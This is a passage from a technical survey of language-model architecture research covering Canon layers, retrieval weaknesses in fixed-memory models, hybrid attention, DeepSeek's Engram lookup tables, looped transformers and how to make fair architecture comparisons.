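*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested this with 64 pretraining runs. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights and trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The runs compared transformers with three kinds of model that keep a fixed-size memory, each with and without added Canon layers and at two or three learning rates. The results became public in December 2025, before the full manuscript.

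For transformers, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it in all four settings, measured by the average of 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense. At 8 billion weights, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU with about 28% fewer tokens. The saving was 32% at 3 billion weights and 25% at 1.3 billion, so it shows no sign of shrinking. A slow implementation of the layers lengthens each training step by about 13%, which reduces the saving in time to about 20%. A faster one adds only 2 to 3%. (The Canon transformers also applied their usual encoding of word order to only a quarter of each head's numbers, so the saving belongs to the two changes together.)

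The second result concerns the memory itself. In the notation used earlier for linear attention, gated linear attention lets old contents fade and adds each new pair:

$$M_t=\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top}.$$

Gated DeltaNet first checks what the memory already returns for the key, and writes only the correction:

$$M_t=\alpha_tM_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t-\alpha_tM_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}.$$

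Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives and $\beta_t$ how strongly the model writes. Allen-Zhu gave both designs the same memory size, the same division of weights and identical batches of data. These are the averages over the 13 tests:

| Design | 1.3 billion weights | With Canon | 8 billion weights | With Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
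| Gated linear attention | 56.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 67.2 |

With Canon, Gated DeltaNet's lead over the simpler design nearly disappeared, and the two models' loss curves were almost identical throughout training. Allen-Zhu concludes that the correction step may mostly be an indirect way of mixing neighbouring tokens. That is a reasonable reading for loss and standard tests, but it may not hold for recall, because in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments a layer that corrects its memory stored more pairs than the simplest design. Gated DeltaNet also kept a one-point lead on MMLU at the largest size.

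The small tests had predicted most of this. They had shown that Canon helps transformers, and that it helps gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba-2 least, which brings gated linear attention level with Gated DeltaNet. They had also shown that models with a fixed-size memory are poor at retrieval. One claim, that adding Canon layers never hurts, did not hold up, since Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion weights lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU. The small tests also did not predict the size of the effect. In them, models with Canon followed chains two to four times as long, but the gain on standard tests was about one point. For gated linear attention, the token saving shrank from 62% at the smallest size to 24% at the largest.

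Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion weights and Marin with 535 billion, have since added short convolutions in similar places. This shows that short convolutions are practical at that size, but not how much they help.

### What standard benchmarks missed

On the 13 standard tests, nearly all the models with a fixed-size memory matched or beat the ordinary transformer. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. Without the Wikipedia text, every model was at least 99% accurate. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers stayed above 99%, while the worst of the other models fell to 72.5%. At 8 billion weights, the other models still scored 95 to 98% with 500 tokens. With 2,000 tokens, the best of them scored only 68%, compared with more than 97% for the transformers.

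Five names and years take up very little of the memory, so capacity isn't the problem. A popular retrieval test missed the weakness, with every model scoring above 99% at 500 tokens. That test hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in the text, which stands out as something to store much more than an ordinary birth year does.

Nearly all the models did about as well as guessing (33%) on a two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included background text. Other wordings didn't help, but these were base models and the prompts had no worked examples, so the models may still have a latent ability that examples or a small adapter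 would bring out. The newer frontier models that Greenblatt tested can answer two-step questions about real facts without written reasoning, so the result describes what models of this size learn from a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

### Why hybrids keep some full attention

The retrieval results suggest why designers of efficient models still use some attention. In Allen-Zhu's view, the layers that need less compute handle stored knowledge and very short contexts, while attention retrieves information from further back in the prompt. The 64 runs didn't test this account, because they included no hybrid models.

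Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, looked inside trained hybrids and found that the layers that need less compute do more than this. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models, in which four of the 40 layers use full attention. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value for one key.

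They first cut off the 9-billion-weight Qwen model after each layer in turn and read out its answer. Retrieval stayed at chance until the kept layers included one particular full-attention layer, and then improved sharply. Next, they took two prompts that contained the same list but asked about different keys. They copied the output of the three linear layers just before that full-attention layer from the last token of the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases, depending on the format of the prompt. Copying the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect.

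Further tests showed that the linear layers affect full attention's query but have little influence on the keys it is matched against. They identify the item the question is about, and full attention then locates that item in the text.

Both model families divide the task among their layers in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues replaced layers of a Granite model with the corresponding layers of a Qwen model, joined by fitted linear maps, accuracy rose from 0 or 1% to between 92 and 94%. A linear map alone reached at most 24%, so most of the gain came from the inserted layers.

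So the lower-compute layers in front of an attention layer are part of the retrieval mechanism, and designers may not be able to remove or simplify them safely. The risk varies with the model. Removing the three layers cut the score of a 0.8-billion-weight Qwen model to 13% or less, but the 9-billion-weight model still answered almost every question because later attention layers made up for the loss. This evidence all comes from short lists, so it doesn't establish how hybrids retrieve a fact from a long document.

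### When the choice of test decides the winner

Designers choose the tests, and they don't agree on which abilities matter. Arora and colleagues centred their work on associative recall. Allen-Zhu rejects it as too shallow for comparing architectures, and also leaves out tests on sequences longer than those in training, because the results vary too much from run to run. Yet the clearest weakness in the 64 large runs was in finding a single stated fact, which is a very shallow task. Allen-Zhu's tests did detect this weakness, because Depo includes one-step questions alongside its longer chains, but a designer who strictly excluded shallow tasks would have missed it.

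Even two retrieval tests can give opposite rankings. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared three models with 665 million weights that differ in how they handle word order. The first has full attention and encodes positions in every layer. The second limits half of its layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third also stops encoding positions in the layers that see the whole text. These are their percentages on texts of about 16,000 tokens:

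| Test | Full attention | Windows in half the layers | Windows, and no positions in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 long-text tests | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return every value stored under a key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Pick one key out of four unrelated ones | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Pick one key out of four that share half their words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

The third design has the best average but most often confuses similar keys. Enouen and Galhotra copied activations between prompts and found that this model relies more on an item's meaning and less on its position in the list. That fits the model's strengths and weaknesses but can't fully explain them, because the second model also got worse at telling keys apart without the same change in how it retrieves. On longer texts, the windows accounted for most of the drop with unrelated keys.

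A test can also favour one mechanism because of how it is designed. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a layer similar to the Canon layer, but with mixing weights that change with the input. Its recall task uses keys of one to three tokens, each followed by a marker that gives the key's length. No fixed mixture of neighbouring tokens can separate such keys, so the task was bound to favour the new layer, much as the linear map task favoured MLP-Mixer.

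In this case, the preference carried over to real text. In transformers with about 1.8 billion weights, fixed mixing lowered perplexity from 11.71 to 11.50, and input-dependent mixing lowered it to 11.24. Adding a similar number of weights to widen the feed-forward part instead lowered it only to 11.67. Across models with 150 million to 2 billion weights, Sieberling and colleagues estimate that an ordinary transformer needs 1.33 times as much computation to match their design. The evidence that the layer works comes from these language models rather than from the biased task, which gave the researchers a reason to try it.

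The hardest objection to answer is that a model may lack an ability because of its training data, not its architecture. Small tests supply plenty of examples of the ability in question, so they measure how quickly an architecture learns from suitable examples. Allen-Zhu therefore treats a failure as slow learning, not as proof that the design is incapable. Ordinary text may contain too few such examples for differences in learning speed to matter, and changes to training can remove those differences, as when linear attention caught up on distant recall. Data can also matter more than architecture. On a set of ten standard tests, Nvidia's 8-billion-weight transformer scored about 7 points higher with one filtered and rewritten web corpus than with another popular one, while Canon added about one point.

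This objection applies most directly to the two-step questions. In the small tests, transformers learned to follow several links much faster than models with a fixed-size memory. The large runs could not test this difference, because almost no model of either kind learned to follow even two links. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple two-step examples into the data early in pretraining. Training a transformer and a gated linear attention model this way, each with 1.3 billion weights, would show whether the predicted difference appears once models can learn the skill from their data. Each run would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what a run at 8 billion weights takes.

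## Should architects build in what networks learn by themselves?

Canon layers build in the mixing of neighbouring tokens, which transformers otherwise have to learn. If networks reliably use up layers or training text to learn some other structure, a designer could build that in too and free the capacity for other things.

The best-known objection comes from Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so built-in knowledge that helps during one research project tends to lose to general methods afterwards. One of his examples is chess, where the methods that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most chess researchers, who had been trying to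 capture how people understand the game.

In his essay, Sutton accepts some built-in structure. He recommends building in "only the meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, not the discoveries themselves. Attention is also a design decision, so the dispute is about which structures count as methods and which as content.

### Designed and emergent modules

A module is a part of a system that specialises in one kind of work. Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two ways to get one. With *architectural modularity*, a designer joins separate components, for instance a language model and a calculator. With *emergent modularity*, the designer trains the whole system together, under conditions that encourage specialised parts to form. ("Emergent" here means only that nobody laid out the parts, not that they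 are missing from smaller models.)

Language models form specialised parts without a designer building them in. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons language models use on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that rely on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that rely on different brain networks. Designers therefore don't need to build in these modules for a model to have them, and the remaining argument for doing so is cost.

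Many current models combine the two approaches. A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The designer sets the number of experts, and training determines what each one does. The model can store far more weights than it uses on any single token, which matters for testing both of the designs below.

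### A table for names and set phrases

Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, is the clearest recent attempt to build in something that networks learn. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from an earlier experiment that put into words what a model had computed at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". After one or two layers the result was a country in the United Kingdom. At the fourth layer it was a royal title, and only at the sixth was it Diana herself. The name always refers to the same person, so Cheng and colleagues regard this as a waste of layers. Engram looks such things up in a table:

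1. It gives tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. It turns each sequence into a row number with a *hash function*, a fixed piece of arithmetic. A separate row for every possible sequence of three tokens would take about $10^{15}$ rows, so different sequences have to share rows. To limit the confusion, Engram has eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.
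4. It joins the 16 vectors it has retrieved into one long vector $e_t$.
5. It compares this vector with $h_t$, the model's own vector at that position, and scales the result before adding it to the model's activations.

The last step is the gate:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t\cdot\bar k_t}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad k_t=W_Ke_t,\qquad \text{output}=\alpha_t\,W_Ve_t.$$

The bars mean that both vectors are rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. Training sets the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ along with the rows of the tables. $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when $k_t$ and $h_t$ point in similar directions, which lets the retrieved content through, and close to 0 when they point in opposite directions.

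The lookup depends only on the last few tokens, so the gate is the only step that uses the wider context. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gate varies in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram. For the phrase "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Engram at equal size

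A table adds weights, so Cheng and colleagues took the same number away elsewhere. They began with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion weights, cut the number of routed experts per layer from 72 to 55, and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for the tables. Both models use 3.8 billion weights per token, and both trained on the same 262 billion tokens. These are their scores:

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
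|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (hard BIG-Bench tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about little-known things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Tracking variables through a long text | 77.0 | 89.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.)

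The memory helped more with BBH and long texts than with facts, where it might be expected to help most. In smaller models, the team also varied how much of the spare capacity (the weights that a model stores but doesn't use on a given token) went to the tables. The best share was 20 to 25%, which lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711 in a model with about 10 billion weights. With about 60% in the tables, the model did only as well as one without tables.

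For the long-text tests, Cheng and colleagues controlled for loss. They took an Engram checkpoint from earlier in pretraining, when its loss matched the other model's final loss, and gave both models the same further training on long texts. The Engram model still did better at finding several items, where it scored 97.0, and at tracking variables, where it scored 87.2. This is evidence against the idea that an architecture affects abilities only through the loss it reaches. But the advantage wasn't general, since the models scored 89.0 and 88.0 at picking one item out of many similar ones.

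### Does the table free up layers?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the early layers no longer having to reassemble familiar phrases, which leaves more depth for reasoning and more attention for distant text. Three findings support this. The predictions read out from the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final answer than the other model's early predictions were to its own. The activations at the Engram model's fifth layer were most like those at about the twelfth layer of the other model. And in a smaller model, a single table worked best at the second layer and less well at later ones, as expected if the table replaces work done by early layers.

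The team compared layers at the last token of names, where the table supplies information. The comparison therefore suggests that the model identifies names in earlier layers, but not that its later layers do more reasoning. A direct test would be to have both models follow chains of facts without writing out the steps, and measure whether Engram can follow longer chains than the other model.

Switching off the tables in the trained model cut its TriviaQA score to 29% of the original and its score on a reading comprehension test to 93%. Chen and colleagues report that doing the same in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. The model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong. These drops are much larger than the benefit of adding the tables. On PopQA, the 27-billion-weight model that never had a table scored only 0.2 points lower than the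 model with one, so a network without a table apparently stores about as many of those facts in its other weights. This fits the idea that Engram frees capacity, though it suggests that the capacity may be storage as much as depth.

The gates in the released model are consistent with this. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of the rare word "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 such questions, table rows for very common token pairs received 32% of pair lookups at that layer but accounted for only 3.8% of the estimated importance of those lookups. The questions are about obscure things, which favours rare rows, but gates were also lower for common sequences in ordinary English, Chinese and code. The table seems to work more as a store of rare facts than as a shortcut for set phrases.

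Engram's table can also be kept in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than memory on the processor, because the row numbers depend only on the tokens and a computer can fetch the rows in advance. In one test, a table of 100 billion weights slowed the model by less than 3%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report, describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram. The model leaves out a short convolution that followed the gate in the original design, because the gain didn't justify the complexity.

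### A table that did nothing

Training shut off a similar table in another pair of models. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that one researcher built from scratch, the larger with 10 billion weights. After pretraining, the average gate value was at most 0.0031 everywhere. Deleting the larger model's table, which held 1.77 billion weights, changed the loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suggests two reasons. The layers before the first lookup were Mamba-2 layers, whose short convolutions already combine neighbouring tokens, and too many phrases shared rows. If the first reason is right, two built-in parts can each be useful and still duplicate each other. But the design was also weaker than Engram. Its gate compared the model's activations with a fixed learned vector instead of the retrieved content, so it couldn't detect whether that content fitted. Its tables had about 1.7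 million rows each, compared with about 16 million in DeepSeek's model.

Whether the idea works also depends on the kind of data. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that switching off the module in an image generator ruined the pictures, but replacing its learned gate with a small constant one gave slightly better results. Swapping the retrieved content for content from the same class of image worked no better than swapping in content from a different class. The module was supplying general statistics of image patches, not looking anything up. Images may have no close equivalent of a name, which is a short fixed sequence that stands for one thing.

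### Running the same layers twice

*Looped* models build in repetition by passing each token through the same block of layers two or more times. The model therefore needs to learn an operation only once, even if it is useful at several depths. A fact stored in the block is also available again on the next pass, which is why running the layers twice helped with two-hop questions.

Whether looping is worthwhile depends heavily on the model it is compared with. A model that runs 12 layers twice uses about twice the computation of a 12-layer model with the same number of weights, and about the same computation as a 24-layer model with twice as many weights.

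Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held the computation equal. They trained 116 models, each of which ran 20 layers in total, with a middle block that ran one, two, four or eight times. They then fitted

$$L=E+A\,\bigl(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\bigr)^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the weights used once per token, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those in the repeated block, $r$ the passes and $D$ the training tokens. If $r$ passes through one block were as good as $r$ different blocks, $\varphi$ would be 1. If the extra passes were useless, it would be 0. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes are worth about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights and four passes matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. The gap in loss was about the same in a run with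 20 times the computation.

Looped models do worse by that measure, but these also had as little as a third of the ordinary model's weights. *SMELT* (2026), a study by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used mixture-of-experts models to remove this disadvantage. In one pair, the looped model ran the middle six of its 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the team narrowed its vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights. They also kept the memory that attention needs for earlier text nearly equal between the two models.

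With all three budgets matched, looping saved 7 to 10% of the training computation at $10^{20}$ operations and 15 to 18% at $10^{21}$. The uncertainty is large, with intervals at the higher budget running from about 8% to 28%. The extra depth alone doesn't explain the result. An ordinary model with 18 different layers, matched in the same way, had a loss of 1.954, worse than the 1.945 of an ordinary model with 12 layers. The looped model, which also runs 18 layers, had a loss of 1.926.

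It is less clear that the second pass adds a new step of reasoning. In SMELT models, both passes mostly use the same experts and attend to the same tokens, and the second adds larger updates in a similar direction. It seems to strengthen the result of the first pass more than build on it. It also shifts some attention to relevant tokens from the opening ones, which often receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. With equal computation, three or four passes did worse than two.

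Other trade-offs can also favour looping. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compared two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per weight with ordinary models trained on 160, and the looped models reached a given loss with less computation. For small models that had already been trained on a lot of text, a second loop was a better use of computation than more text. *Parcae* (2026) kept the number of weights fixed and found that the best number of loops grows roughly as training computation to the power 0.4, so with ten times the computation it rises about 2.5 times. Adding loops to an already trained model brought gains that soon levelled off.

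### Which advantages shrink with scale

If the bitter lesson applies to these designs, their advantage should shrink as computation grows. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) found several designs that behaved this way, after training ten kinds of network with 15 million to 40 billion weights. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search built from attention and convolutions, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 compared with 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 compared with 1.49). One increase in size improved the ordinary transformer by 8.4% but improved Performer, an early form of linear attention, by only 2.7%. The ordinary transformer improved fastest as the networks grew, though it was not the best at every size.

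The designs that scaled badly included the Universal Transformer, an early looped model. Looping and linear attention have both since returned in forms that do much better. Tay and colleagues' largest Universal Transformer had 283 million weights, while an ordinary transformer that used somewhat more computation had 738 million. Having so few weights could explain much of the Universal Transformer's poor performance. A design may therefore scale badly because of how it was implemented, even if the underlying idea is good.

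In vision, more data can do what more computation does in Sutton's argument. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image networks with recordings from the visual system of primates. Networks with built-in convolutions resembled the recordings even before training and needed less data to improve, but larger training sets reduced the difference. (Resemblance to a brain is not the same as accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence.)

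The newer language designs don't follow one pattern. SMELT's saving grew with computation. Canon layers kept their benefit in transformers but lost much of it in gated linear attention. Engram lowered the loss by 0.014 in the 10-billion-weight experiment and by 0.012 in the 27-billion-weight one, which used roughly ten times the training computation. Those reductions are nearly equal, but two results from different set-ups don't establish a trend, and both are far below the scale of the largest current models.

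Sutton's warning also fits some of these designs better than others. Training fills every row of Engram's table, and the designers supply a way to store and find information, which is closer to a method than to content. But they also build in the assumption that the last two or three tokens are a good key. This holds for "Princess of Wales" but not for "the woman Charles married in 1981", which the rest of the network still has to work out. Looping relies on an even weaker assumption, that some operations are worth repeating.

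### What a fair test holds equal

Much of the disagreement about built-in structure comes from comparisons that leave something unequal. Four budgets matter most:

- the computation in training and in use
- the number of stored weights
- the memory needed for earlier text
- the amount and kind of training text

Without experts to add, a looped model can't match an ordinary one in both weights and computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore compares its looped model with two ordinary ones, one with the same number of weights (1.4 billion) and one that takes the same computation to run (3.9 billion weights). Training the looped model still takes about four times as much computation per token as training the first and 1.4 times as much as training the second. An improvement over either would have to be large enough to justify the extra computation.

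A fair comparison also gives the ordinary design its own best shape, which the SMELT team looked for by trying several depths. A comparison at one size can't show whether an advantage would persist at other sizes, and if each design is run only once, the random seed could explain the difference. SMELT's runs share this single-run weakness, although the looped model had the lower loss on the answers to free-form tasks in all 96 matched pairs.

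Cheng and colleagues compared models at equal loss, which answers the separate question of whether a design improves particular abilities more than its better predictions would. SMELT also found such an effect. Its looped models did better on standard tests than the ordinary models' results would predict for the same loss.

Finally, someone has to check that each design was trained as its developers intended. Vollmer's configuration file named one optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, but the training program never read that setting and used others. All the attention layers trained with the wrong optimizer for 805 billion tokens, and the loss curve showed no sign of the mistake.
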